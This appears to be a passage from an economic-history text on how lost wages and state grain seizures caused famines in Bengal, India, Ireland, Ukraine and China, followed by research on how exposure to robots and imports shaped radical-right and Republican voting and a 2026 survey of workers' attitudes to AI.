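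## Famine: lost wages and forced industrialisation

British India suffered some of the deadliest famines of the nineteenth century after Lancashire's cloth had undercut Indian spinners and weavers. The two may be connected, since a family that earns nothing cannot buy food. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 and the Chinese famine of 1959–61 had a different connection with industry, because communist governments took grain from peasants to feed the towns and pay for machinery. People who say that industrialisation causes famine often fail to distinguish lost wages from seized harvests.

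### How people starve when food is for sale

In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) defines starvation as "some people not having enough food to eat". A national food shortage is only one possible cause. Sen therefore asks how much food each person's entitlement gives them under their society's rules, and what can reduce that amount.

Suppose a weaver earns 10 coins a week and rice costs 1 coin a kilogram, so he can buy 10 kg. If his pay halves or the price of rice doubles, he can buy 5 kg. If both happen, he can buy only 2.5 kg. He and his wife need 4 kg a week to stay alive, so they can survive either change but not both. Falling wages and rising food prices often coincide, as they did in Europe before the revolutions of 1848.

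A sharecropper, who farms someone else's land in return for part of the crop, is safer than the weaver even if he is usually just as poor. If he takes home 10 kg of rice a week and the harvest falls by a fifth, he still has 8 kg, whatever the price. Sen therefore expects a sudden rise in food prices to hurt farm labourers, weavers, shoemakers and barbers more than the people who grow food.

Sen counted social security among a person's entitlements and argued that it, not high average income, prevents famine in rich countries. Unemployment in Britain and America was high when he wrote, and he thought it would have caused widespread starvation without state benefits. On his theory, losing a job can lead to starvation only where people cannot get food through land, family or the state.

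Part of Sen's theory is true by definition, since anyone who starves must have lacked a way to get food. His further claim, that a famine can happen without a fall in the food supply, is testable.

### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main example was Bengal, a province of British India where two to three million people died in 1943 and 1944. He estimated that Bengal had at least 11 per cent more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, according to *Professor Sen's version* by Peter Bowbrick, one of his critics. In Sen's account, wartime inflation raised the incomes of some groups, who ate more and left little for everyone else, and speculation by merchants then turned a minor shortfall into a disastrous one.

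Historians still dispute the size of the harvest. Bengal had little to spare even in a normal year, as Ó Gráda (2010) explains in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*. Its usual crop of 9 million tons of rice came to about a pound a day for an adult man, or less than 2,000 kilocalories. In February 1943 the provincial agriculture minister estimated the new crop at 6.9 million tons and the province's needs at 9.3 million. The colonial authorities blamed hoarders for the high prices. When officials searched for hidden rice, they found only about 100,000 tons in large stocks, roughly 1 per cent of a year's needs. Hoarders may have kept more hidden, but so small a find is hard to reconcile with a famine caused mainly by speculation.

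Ó Gráda calls the Bengal famine a war famine. Japan's capture of Burma in 1942 ended Bengal's rice imports from there. On military advice, officials removed rice from the coastal districts and requisitioned or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, in case Japan invaded. Fishermen and boatmen lost their living at once. A cyclone devastated the district of Midnapur that October, and wartime censors kept the extent of the damage from the public until January. The authorities gave priority to Calcutta, where up to a million people worked in war production. In July 1943 the British war cabinet would offer no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. In September it decided that it could not spare ships to bring more before the next Indian harvest.

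If Ó Gráda's figures are right, Sen was wrong about the supply of food but right about who would starve. When rice became scarce and expensive, the rural poor who had to buy it went hungry first, and government workers with cheap rations were safer. No machine had taken the victims' work. Calcutta's factories were busy, and the boatmen lost their living because of a military order. The Bengal famine is good evidence that a collapse in what people can buy may kill millions, but it provides no evidence that industry causes such a collapse.

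### Indian weavers and Irish spinners

Karl Marx believed that machines had starved weavers in India. In *Capital* he quoted the governor-general of the 1830s as saying that "the bones of the cotton-weavers are bleaching the plains of India", though historians doubt that the governor-general wrote it. The Indian textile industry certainly declined, but the causes are uncertain.

The economists David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson divided the decline into two periods. Between about 1750 and 1810, they argued, the break-up of the Mughal empire and a series of droughts made Indian farming less productive. Grain became more expensive, so weavers needed higher money wages to live, and Indian cloth lost its price advantage in foreign markets before Lancashire's factories could undersell it everywhere. Cheap factory cloth became the main cause only after about 1810. They had no reliable counts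 of weavers for most of this time and relied on changes in prices and wages, so the division between the periods is approximate. If they are right, poor harvests led to the loss of trade in the first period, rather than the loss of trade leading to hunger.

The timing of the worst famines also fits poorly with a simple link to machines. British cloth did most of its damage between about 1810 and 1860, but the deadliest famines of the late nineteenth century came in 1876–78, 1896–97 and 1899–1900, each after the monsoon failed. Lost textile work could still have made these famines worse, because a household that had given up spinning had one less thing to sell when the crops failed, as in the English villages that lost their spinning. Officials recognised that weavers were vulnerable, and the famine codes they wrote in the 1880s included special relief for them. Drought reduced the weavers'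 food supply and also left their customers unable to buy cloth, so in a famine year many lost their income because of the weather and not because of competition from Lancashire.

Industrialisation also brought railways to India. For the years 1861 to 1930, Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson compared how much a shortage of rain affected districts before and after a railway reached them. Once a district had a railway, its grain prices rose less in a drought, because traders could bring grain from elsewhere. Farmers' money incomes became more sensitive to the weather, since a small crop no longer sold for a much higher price. But people's purchasing power became steadier, and poor rains raised death rates much less.

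The same railway could bring in the cloth that ruined a weaver. Suppose it cuts his pay from 10 coins a week to 7. In a normal year, when rice costs 1 coin a kilo, he can buy 7 kg instead of 10. In a drought, rice would cost 3 coins a kilo without the railway but only 1.4 with it. His 10 coins would then buy 3.3 kg without the railway, while his 7 coins would buy 5 kg with it. If he and his wife need 4 kg a week to survive, the railway keeps them alive in the drought, even though it makes them poorer in most years.

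Railways could not help people who had no money to buy grain, and merchants could use them to move grain out of hungry districts to ports and towns where people could pay for it. Critics of British rule said that this happened in 1876–78. Burgess and Donaldson's results do not rule out such cases, but they indicate that the railways saved more people than they harmed, on average and over the whole period.

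Government policy could matter more than either the loss of textile work or the railways. When the rains failed in Bihar, in the north-east, in 1873, the official in charge of relief, Sir Richard Temple, bought nearly half a million tons of rice from Burma, and few people died. Critics attacked the expense. When drought struck the south three years later, the viceroy, Lord Lytton, refused to interfere with the grain trade. Temple, now told to save money, cut the wage on relief works to about a pound of grain a day plus a small coin, in return for heavy labour. More than five million people died. The comparison is imperfect because the second drought was longer and covered a much larger area. But Indian weavers had not become much poorer in the three years between the droughts, so their lost income is unlikely to explain the difference in deaths.

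Ireland is a stronger case for the link between lost work and famine. In the late 1820s mill owners around Belfast began to spin fine linen yarn by machine. Women in the north and north-west had spun yarn at home for sale, often to pay the rent, and within two decades most had lost that income. Their families came to depend even more on the potatoes they grew on small plots. In 1845 potato blight, a fungus-like disease, began to destroy the crop. About a million of Ireland's 8.5 million people died over the next few years.

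Mayo and Sligo, where families had sold a good deal of yarn, had some of the highest death rates in Ireland. Counties near Belfast, where the mills employed some displaced spinners, lost far fewer people. But parts of the south-west where linen had never been as important also suffered terribly. In Flanders, in Belgium, the rural linen trade also collapsed in the 1840s as the blight arrived. Tens of thousands died there, a much smaller share of the population than in Ireland, where some three million people had lived almost entirely on potatoes.

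The Irish evidence suggests that losing spinning work left families with less to fall back on, while the blight determined when they starved and relief influenced how many did. In the summer of 1847 the British government fed about three million people a day from soup kitchens. It closed them that autumn and left Irish ratepayers to pay for relief, although the famine was far from over. None of these cases fully separates the effects of lost work from those of failed harvests and inadequate relief, but in none of them was unemployment caused by machines enough by itself to cause famine. English hand spinners also lost their work, but parish relief and a mixed economy protected them from famine, if not from poverty.

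### Grain for industry in the Soviet Union

Four fifths of the Soviet population were peasants in the mid-1920s, but Stalin's government wanted to build heavy industry quickly. It needed grain to feed the workers and to export. From late 1929 it forced peasants to give up their land, livestock and tools to collective farms. The farms delivered the state's share of the harvest and set aside seed before the members divided the rest. Naumenko notes in *Stalin's Famine* that one collective granary is easier to search than a hundred households. The state could now take everything above subsistence, so peasants had little reason to grow a surplus. Many slaughtered their animals instead of handing them over, and the number of horses fell by 42 per cent between 1929 and 1932.

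Estimates of the deaths that followed range from 5 to 10.8 million. The most cited total is seven million, of whom roughly 40 per cent died in Ukraine and another 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan. It is hard to establish whether there was enough food to prevent this, because Soviet officials exaggerated their harvests. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) got around the problem by using a secret report that gave planners the true share of each harvest the state had taken. Officials had measured the grain they collected, so dividing that amount by the share gives the size of the harvest.

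| Harvest | Grown in Ukraine (million tons) | Taken by the state (million tons) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

After the 1932 harvest, people in rural Ukraine had about 0.5 kg of grain each a day, down from 1 kg the year before. Soviet guidelines implied a need of 0.78 kg. If the state had taken no grain from the villages, they would have had 1.01 kg. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in the republic could have had 0.79 kg. Normal losses in storage and transport, which Markevich and colleagues put at about 5 per cent, would have reduced this to slightly below the guideline level. But the guidelines allowed for hard physical work, and peasants got about a third of their calories from other foods, so rations at that level would have caused hunger but not mass death. The rest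 of the Soviet Union had about 1 kg per person without Ukraine's grain, so on these figures no one had to starve in Ukraine to save people elsewhere.

Historians disagree about why the 1932 harvest was so small. *The Political Economy of Famine* (Naumenko, 2021) found that the weather in 1931 and 1932 should have produced harvests close to the average of the late 1920s. It attributes up to 8.1 per cent of Ukraine's excess deaths to the weather and up to 52 per cent to collectivisation, because mortality was higher in districts that the state had collectivised more thoroughly. The historian Mark Tauger, who has long blamed natural disasters for much of the shortfall, says in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933* that her calculations rest on "invalid and incorrect evidence". Even if he is right, the weather does not explain why the state took a larger share of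 a smaller harvest.

### Whether the state targeted Ukrainians

Many historians believe that Stalin used the famine against Ukrainians. Others reply that Ukrainians suffered more because they lived in grain-growing areas. Markevich and colleagues used data for 19 large provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus from 1923 to 1940 to test whether provinces with more Ukrainians had more deaths in 1933 than others with similar grain production and a similar share of townspeople.

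A province inhabited only by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians, when normal mortality was about 21 per 1,000. Provinces with more grain did not have fewer deaths, as they would have if a bad harvest alone had caused the famine. Ukrainian areas had also not suffered more than others in the famine of 1892, under the tsars, so their way of life or farming does not seem to have made them unusually vulnerable.

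No one recorded deaths by ethnicity, so the regional totals might mislead, as with the Nazi vote, and the dead might not have been Ukrainian. Several checks make this unlikely. The pattern appears among districts within the same province, and in Russia and Belarus alone. Other minorities did not die at unusual rates. After the famine, the Ukrainian share of the rural population in these areas fell and never recovered, although the researchers call that result imprecise.

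The state took more grain from Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues compare provinces in the famine year with the same provinces in other years, and estimate that the state took an extra 18 percentage points of the harvest from a wholly Ukrainian province. The Five-Year Plan published in 1928 had already set higher collection targets for Ukrainian provinces than for other provinces with the same expected output.

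They estimate that 92 per cent of famine deaths in Ukraine would not have happened if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people. The extra grain taken from Ukrainian areas accounts for about half of this effect. Other policies, such as seizing potatoes and closing the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus in January 1933, probably explain some of the rest. These percentages apply to the roughly 1.5 million excess deaths in Ukraine that their statistical model predicts, well below the 2.6 to 3.9 million that demographers estimate. Officials probably left many deaths unrecorded. The 92 per cent also overlaps with Naumenko's 52 per cent for collectivisation, since Ukrainian districts were collectivised more intensively than others.

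None of this proves that Stalin planned to kill Ukrainians. No one has found an order to starve them, and the harvests that planners expected in 1928 would have left everyone enough to eat. Markevich and colleagues think the state may have meant only to leave Ukrainians with less, then decided in 1932 to collect the grain even though people would die. They hold the government responsible either way. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that the government could "lose Ukraine", and in May 1933 he accused starving peasants of waging a "silent war" against it.

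### How a fixed quota causes a famine

China's famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other in history, though the fall in the harvest was small by comparison. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years. By then, peasants worked on collective farms, could not legally trade or store grain privately, and ate in communal kitchens. Grain per head fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, yet the state took 24 per cent of that year's harvest, up from 19 per cent in 1958 and 15 per cent in 1957.

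A fixed grain quota can turn a poor harvest into a famine. A hypothetical village harvests 100 tons of grain, needs 55 to survive and owes the state 35, so it keeps 65. One year the harvest falls to 85 tons but the quota stays at 35, so the village keeps only 50 and people starve. A 15 per cent fall in the harvest has cut the villagers' food by 23 per cent. If the state had taken 35 per cent of the actual harvest instead, they would have kept just over 55 tons and survived.

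A fixed quota can also put people on the best farmland at the greatest risk of starving. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) show how in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, using an imaginary country with two farming regions and a city. Each of the three needs 100 tons of food a year. The harvest is good in four years out of five and 20 per cent smaller everywhere in the other. Before the harvest is known, the government works out each region's average harvest, plans to give everyone an equal share of the total, and fixes the quotas accordingly.

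| Tons (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a good year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Average harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Grain the state takes | 106 | 29 | – |
| Grain the state delivers | – | – | 134 |
| Food in a good year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tons and needs only 300. Equal shares would give each place 112 tons, but Region A is left with 94 and starves, although it grew twice what it needed. Its harvest was 40 tons below the average that the quota assumed, and B's was only 27 tons below. A's higher productivity does not protect it, because farmers in neither region can keep their own crop, and its larger loss in tons comes entirely out of its own food.

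The example depends on productive regions losing more grain in a bad year while remaining the most productive. Meng and colleagues found this pattern in China, where output per head fell most in the provinces that had produced the most, but their ranking barely changed.

### The evidence from China

Rural China still had enough food on average after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, according to figures that Meng and colleagues assembled for 19 provinces. The countryside had 2,329 kilocalories per person per day, and they estimated that an average person needed 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth and 804 to stay alive. People would waste away on 804, so that figure is too low a standard for judging the government, but the average supply was well above even the higher figure.

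Meng and colleagues calculated that the government would have had to take 73 per cent of the 1959 harvest to push the countryside as a whole below the survival level. It reported taking 24 per cent. The famine must therefore have happened because some places kept far too little food while others had enough. The government may have exaggerated the harvest or understated how much it took, though officials corrected the published figures after Mao's death.

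Meng and colleagues compared each province's deaths with the amount of grain it could produce. They did not trust harvest reports from the Great Leap, so they estimated production from rainfall, temperature, soil, land and rural population, using the relationships that held in other years. In ordinary years, death rates were no higher or lower in more productive provinces than in others, but during the famine they were higher. The pattern was the same in 511 counties, where they used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born in the famine years, because more had died or fewer had been born.

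This is the opposite of what one would expect in a market famine, where people die in the places that grow too little to eat or sell. It fits the quota explanation, which Meng and colleagues then tested directly. The Chinese government usually needed more than a year to establish how much a region had grown, so it based quotas on old harvests. Meng and colleagues estimated what planners expected from each province by projecting recent growth forward from its output two years earlier. Where the actual harvest fell further below that expectation, the countryside kept less grain and more people died. The researchers attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths to this mechanism.

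The estimate relies on a reconstruction of what the planners expected, and it cannot separate the harm done by taking too much grain from the harm done by returning it too late. By this estimate, more than half of the deaths also had other causes. Officials diverted farm workers to making steel, and communal kitchens wasted food. Ambitious local leaders promised impossible harvests, so the state raised their quotas. Another study, by James Kung and Shuo Chen, attributes about 16 per cent of the deaths to radical provincial leaders who took more grain. Meng and colleagues found that such radicalism was, if anything, weaker in the productive provinces, so it does not explain why those provinces suffered more.

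A fixed quota explains the famine in Ukraine less well. Soviet grain collections there fell from 7.3 million tons in 1931 to 4.2 million in 1932, roughly in line with the harvest, so the share the state took was more rigid than the tonnage. Naumenko thinks officials collected too much from traditionally productive areas because they could not tell how little grain was there, which resembles the explanation for China. But she and her colleagues also found that the state treated Ukrainians more harshly than others with similar harvests. Nothing comparable has been found in China, where many of the victims lived in the Communist Party's rural heartland.

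### Why the state kept taking grain

Both governments distrusted reports from the countryside, and the system they had built gave them reason to. Peasants who could keep none of their surplus had an incentive to hide it. Local officials might report too little grain to protect their villages or too much to win promotion. A fixed quota prevents lies about the harvest from changing how much grain is demanded, but it does the same to honest reports of disaster. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned Chinese leaders in July 1959 that the Great Leap was failing, they ignored him, and procurement rose that autumn.

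China and the Soviet Union collected so much grain to support industry, but industrialisation did not require taking it from starving people. China exported only about 2 per cent of the grain it produced in the late 1950s, and the state was adding another 4 to 5 million tons a year to its reserves. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain from those reserves to the villages and importing food. By 1965 it had cut procurement to about 10 per cent of the harvest, and it kept the share between 6 and 19 per cent for the next twenty years. China continued to industrialise and had no more famines. The Soviet Union also eased its policy somewhat after 1933 by making quotas more predictable and letting collective farmers keep private plots and sell what was left after deliveries.

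The communists had taken power in both countries partly by promising peasants land, but the peasants now had few ways to resist or escape. Soviet police turned back people trying to leave Ukraine, and China prevented peasants from migrating, which closed off what Hirschman calls exit. Voice, his term for protest, was dangerous. Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press and the threat of losing an election force governments to act. Bengal in 1943 fits this up to a point. Ó Gráda describes how the Calcutta newspaper *The Statesman* first repeated the official line and then, from August, published photographs of the starving that made headlines around the world. Soviet and Chinese peasants had no newspaper that could do the same and no elections in which to threaten the government.

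In Sen's terms, these peasants lost their entitlement to the food they had grown, but not by losing their jobs. Both governments wanted more labour from the countryside, and the famine left them short of it. After 1933 the Soviet government sent many more tractors to the areas where Ukrainians had lived, which replaced workers who had died. In 1960 China no longer had enough healthy workers to farm the land, so the government sent back villagers who had recently moved to the towns to build industry.

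## Automation and voting since the late twentieth century

The workers who lost out to industrial robots from the 1990s onwards mostly lived in democracies and could punish their governments at elections, unlike the Soviet and Chinese peasants whose governments took their grain. The workers' reaction is also much easier to measure. Caprettini and Voth had to look for threshing machines in newspaper advertisements, and historians of the Nazi vote had only district totals. For recent decades, surveys record people's party choice, age, schooling and job, and the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts the robots in use each year by country and industry.

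The counts do not show where in a country the robots are, so researchers estimate each region's exposure from its industries. Suppose a tenth of a region's workers make cars, and the country's car makers add five robots for every 1,000 car workers. The car industry then adds 0.5 robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure, and the other industries' contributions are added in the same way. Researchers use the mix of industries from before the robots spread, because robots change how many people work in each industry.

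### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voting in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Radical-right parties, such as the National Front in France, are nationalist, oppose immigration and compete in elections.

A person's current job is a poor measure of how robots have affected them. A car worker who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would count as unaffected, because robots do not clean restaurants. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each person would have held each job in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, schooling and region. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do that job, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the recent growth in the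 stock of robots in the person's country.

Take an invented man with little schooling in a factory region. In the early 1990s he would have had a 50 per cent chance of being a machine operator (score 0.9), a 30 per cent chance of being a driver (0.7) and a 20 per cent chance of working in a shop (0.5). His vulnerability is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.76.

A female graduate in the same region, who would probably have been a teacher, might score 0.21. If the country's robots increased by 20 per cent in the two years before an election, his exposure would be 0.152 and hers 0.042. The main estimate in *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier and longer draft, implies that this gap would make him about 6 percentage points more likely than her to vote for the radical right.

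Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may be more content with mainstream parties, and this could hide part of robots' effect on voting. Anelli and colleagues therefore used the average robot growth in the other countries as an instrumental variable for each country's own growth. New robot technology reaches every country at about the same time, and French politics has little influence on how many robots Swedish firms buy.

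According to a summary of the published result by Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, a person at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a person at the 25th. The effect is large, since average support for these parties in the sample was only about 5 per cent. In the north of France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed reached 6.5 points.

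Within one country and one election, robot growth is the same for everyone, so all the differences in exposure come from age, sex, schooling and region. Men with little schooling may vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and the method would still attribute their votes to robots. The instrument does not remove this weakness. When the draft controls for occupational class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, the estimate falls by about a quarter. The published study also controls for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, and globalisation, and still finds the link.

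The draft's comparison of regions is safer on this point, because it controls for age, sex and schooling separately. In the survey data, people in a region with one standard deviation more robot exposure were 1.4 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right. In the official results of 83 elections in 14 countries, the difference was 1.8 points, and the average radical-right vote was 5.7 per cent. However, comparing regions averages together the winners and losers within each one.

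These effects seem too large to come from the jobs that robots destroyed directly. One standard deviation of exposure is roughly 20 extra robots per 100,000 workers over two years. Anelli and colleagues cite an American estimate that each robot eliminates about six jobs in its local area, which would mean 120 lost jobs per 100,000 workers. But 1.8 points is 1,800 votes in every 100,000, so most of the extra radical-right voters cannot have just lost a job to a robot. Some may have failed to get a factory job that their fathers would have got. A German study found that robots cut factory jobs and that business services firms created about as many new ones, but fewer factory jobs were open to people starting work. Others may have had lower pay or feared for the future. Exposed people in the survey were less likely to have a permanent contract, and less satisfied with their government and with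 democracy. Robots may also have gone to regions that were already in trouble for other reasons, although the estimates hold when the draft allows each region its own long-term trend.

### Robots, imports and the 2016 election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked in *Political machinery* whether robots had won Donald Trump the 2016 US presidential election. They calculated the rise in robot exposure between 2011 and 2015 in 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and compared it with each county's swing to the Republicans between 2012 and 2016. The swing was larger where exposure had risen more. But rural and less educated areas had more exposure and would probably have swung to Trump anyway, so they controlled for these and other differences and compared only counties in the same state. After these adjustments, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with an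 extra Republican gain of 0.5 percentage points.

Frey and colleagues used as an instrument each area's mix of industries in 1980, long before the events of the 2010s, and this raised the estimate to 1.3 points. Another instrument, based on robot use in Europe, predicted American robot use too weakly to help once all the controls were included.

They then asked what would have happened with fewer new robots. Michigan's exposure had risen by about 1.6 robots per 1,000 workers. If the rise had been a tenth smaller, Trump would have lost

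1.309 × 0.1 × 1.6 ≈ 0.21

percentage points of the vote there and Hillary Clinton would have gained them. That changes the margin by 0.42 points, and Trump won Michigan by 0.22. With 95 per cent fewer new robots, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have switched as well and Clinton would have won the election, 278 electoral votes to 260.

The result depends heavily on the larger estimate of 1.3 points, and even then Pennsylvania switches by only 0.01 percentage points. If the effect of a robot was 0.5 points, as in the simple comparison, only Michigan switches and Trump still wins. The margin of error around the 1.3 estimate extends almost down to 0.5. The calculation also assumes that fewer robots would have changed nothing else, but some firms without robots might have closed or moved production abroad.

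Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied a different cause of lost factory work, competition from China, in *Importing Political Polarization?*. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010, and the American towns that made the same goods lost jobs. The study isolated the part of the rise in imports that came from changes in China rather than from American demand. In a related note, the researchers calculated that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had risen half as much. Both calculations can be right, because about 78,000 votes decided those states. Any factor that shifted the vote there by a point could have decided the election, including many that economists do not measure.

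| Study | Who is compared | Vote | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anelli and colleagues | People with high and low robot exposure | Radical right, 1999–2015 | 3.5 |
| Frey and colleagues | Counties with high and low robot exposure | Republican gain, 2012–2016 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Autor and colleagues | Counties with high and low exposure to Chinese imports | Republican gain, 2000–2016 | 1.0 |

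In each row, "high" means more exposed than three quarters of the sample and "low" means less exposed than three quarters. The lower American figure for robots comes from the simple comparison and the higher one from the instrumental-variable estimate.

A shift of about one percentage point in the vote can still change who governs. After 2010, House districts with high import exposure were 11.8 percentage points more likely to have a Republican member than those with low exposure, although the Republican share of the vote there hardly changed. The party gained mainly in close districts. These estimates are imprecise, and a different study, covering elections from 1992 to 2008, found that more open trade with China helped the Democrats.

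All three studies measure votes in countries that kept holding competitive elections, and none measures riots or political violence. They cannot show what happens when a large part of the workforce loses its income at once, as in Germany after 1929, because that did not happen in the places and years they cover. Like the studies of interwar votes, they miss any change in mood that affected a whole country.

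### Why the losers turned right

Economic theory usually predicts that people who lose out will want more redistribution and so vote for the left. In surveys, workers in jobs at risk of automation do say they want the government to do more about inequality. But in the 2019 draft, exposure to robots moved votes away from the pro-trade left and the liberal right, and towards right-wing parties that favoured protection from foreign competition. The gain for left-wing parties that favoured such protection was too small to distinguish from chance.

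One explanation is that voters could choose only among the existing parties. Anelli and colleagues argue that the main parties of left and right had moved closer together on tax and welfare, and that promises to compensate people who lost out became less credible as governments ran short of money, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. The radical right offered protection from imports and immigrants, and sometimes proposed taxing firms that used robots. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 85 per cent of Americans favoured restricting robots to dangerous jobs, but few politicians proposed this. Frey's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, mentions Bill de Blasio, who as a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination promised to make firms get a permit before automating jobs away, but soon dropped out of the race.

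Trade unions used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties. In a separate study of 15 countries from 2002 to 2018, Anelli and others found that union membership fell more in regions with more exposure to robots. Unions did not clearly shrink within the industries that automated, but workers moved from these industries into others with few union members. Stanig told PsyPost that the team suspected the decline of unions was part of the reason for the turn to the right. This fits the earlier history of Sweden and Germany, where strong unions helped turn discontent into reform, but a fall in membership does not show how former members voted.

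People may also have blamed the wrong cause. Psychologists have found that people choosing whom to dismiss pick more immigrants when the reason is new machinery than when it is a general reorganisation. Other researchers found that people want protection from imports even when told that technology caused the job losses. Many workers did blame technology, however. In a 2014 survey of Americans without work, 35 per cent gave it as a reason, slightly more than the 32 per cent who named jobs going overseas. Blaming imports may have been attractive because a government can visibly act against them, for example with a tariff, and because the damage is easier to see. Autor and colleagues point out that technology has affected rich cities as well as factory towns, while Chinese competition fell mainly on towns that specialised in labour-intensive goods. Firms that adopt robots also tend to be successful,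 as Colantone told Bocconi, whereas imports closed whole industrial districts.

The American evidence by race is the best reason to doubt that job loss by itself pushes people to the right. Autor and colleagues found that import competition helped conservative Republicans in majority-white counties. In other counties it helped liberal Democrats, whose chance of winning a seat rose by about 21 percentage points between 2002 and 2016 in the more exposed places. Moderate Democrats lost the most in both groups of counties. The second group contains few counties, and the researchers warn that such splits can produce false findings. But the pattern resembles the German one, in which the slump sent the unemployed to the Communists and shopkeepers to the Nazis.

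Autor and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the split. White and minority voters may each have backed the politicians they expected to win them a larger share of shrinking public funds. Or hardship may have led people to think of themselves less as workers and more as members of a nation or an ethnic group, a shift that politicians then encouraged. Their data cannot show which is right. The second explanation has the advantage of also explaining why support for tariffs rose while demand for redistribution did not.

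Loss of status is the other main explanation. Between the late 1980s and 2014, men with less education in rich countries came to place themselves lower in society, and people who place themselves low are more likely to support the radical right. Benefits might replace a factory worker's wage but not the standing that came with the job, which would explain why generous welfare states such as Sweden also have large radical-right parties. Anelli and colleagues still find an effect of robots after controlling for the fear of losing status, which suggests that status is not the whole explanation. But if robots cause that fear, controlling for it removes part of their effect, so the test understates the total effect and cannot show how much of it is due to status.

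People who fear a loss seem to react differently from people who have already suffered one. IFOW, a British research institute on work, summarises a study in which the radical right won over voters who were just about managing and expected to become worse off, while those already in hardship became more apathetic. González-Rostani (2022), in *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers*, likewise links exposure to automation with political apathy in 23 European countries. In the Anelli draft, people exposed to automation felt less able to influence politics. In the United States, however, turnout rose more in districts that faced more Chinese competition. A shock that hits a whole town may bring candidates and money to its elections, while a worker who loses out alone may stop voting.

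### Telephone operators and tractors

Earlier in the twentieth century, two large waves of automation in the United States caused much less political trouble. Around 1920, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network. Cities switched at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares young women in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not.

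Most of the telephone operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who came of age after the change were as likely to have work as before. More of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants and other services. Feigenbaum and Gross followed the women who were already operators through census records and found that ten years later they were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid jobs or not working. In Victorian bootmaking, by contrast, the men already in the trade mostly kept their work, while the young stopped entering it.

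American women could vote from 1920, but the operators' losses had little effect on national politics. When the Senate voted in 1930 to remove dial telephones from its offices, senators complained that they had to do the operators' work themselves. The women affected were relatively few and spread over many cities and years, and many would soon have left the job to marry anyway. Parents who might have worried about their daughters' prospects could see other offices hiring. But the change overlapped with the depression of the 1930s, and people at the time feared that the lost openings for young workers would never come back.

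Tractors displaced far more people. American farms had about 250,000 of them in 1920 and 4.7 million in 1960. Over those years the number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million to 3 million. The economist Wassily Leontief joked, in a remark Frey and colleagues quote, that things might have gone differently if horses could have voted. The farm population fell from about 30 million in 1940 to under 10 million in 1970, yet national unemployment averaged below 5 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s. Factories and offices were hiring, so people who left the land could usually find work.

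The fate of those families is less well measured than that of the operators, because population counts do not distinguish tenants whom landowners replaced with tractors from those who left for higher pay in Detroit. Being evicted was very different from leaving by choice in the 1930s, when there were few factory jobs to go to. The federal government paid southern landowners to plant less cotton, and many of them evicted their tenants and spent some of the money on tractors. Black and white tenants in Arkansas formed a union in 1934, and planters responded with beatings and more evictions. The protest did not spread beyond the region. During the Second World War, arms factories drew millions of people off the farms before most of the tractors had arrived.

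In both cases other employers were growing quickly, as was also true near English manufacturing towns, where threshing machines led to fewer riots. In the 1990s and 2000s, by contrast, the service jobs that many displaced workers found often paid less and were less secure than the factory work they replaced.

### Attitudes to AI in 2026

The evidence on AI and politics is early and consists largely of what people expect. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. The survey sorted workers by what they most valued in their jobs: 26 per cent chose pay and benefits, a third the work itself, 23 per cent the company of others, and 17 per cent status.

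Workers who valued mainly the pay were the most negative about AI's effect on politics, the furthest left on redistribution and the keenest to tear down existing political institutions. The other groups started out calmer, but expecting AI to damage jobs in their own industry came with a steeper rise in their pessimism about politics and their belief that the system is "rigged". This fits the idea that an income alone would not settle the grievance. One in five workers said they would keep their job even if offered 120 per cent of their salary to stop.

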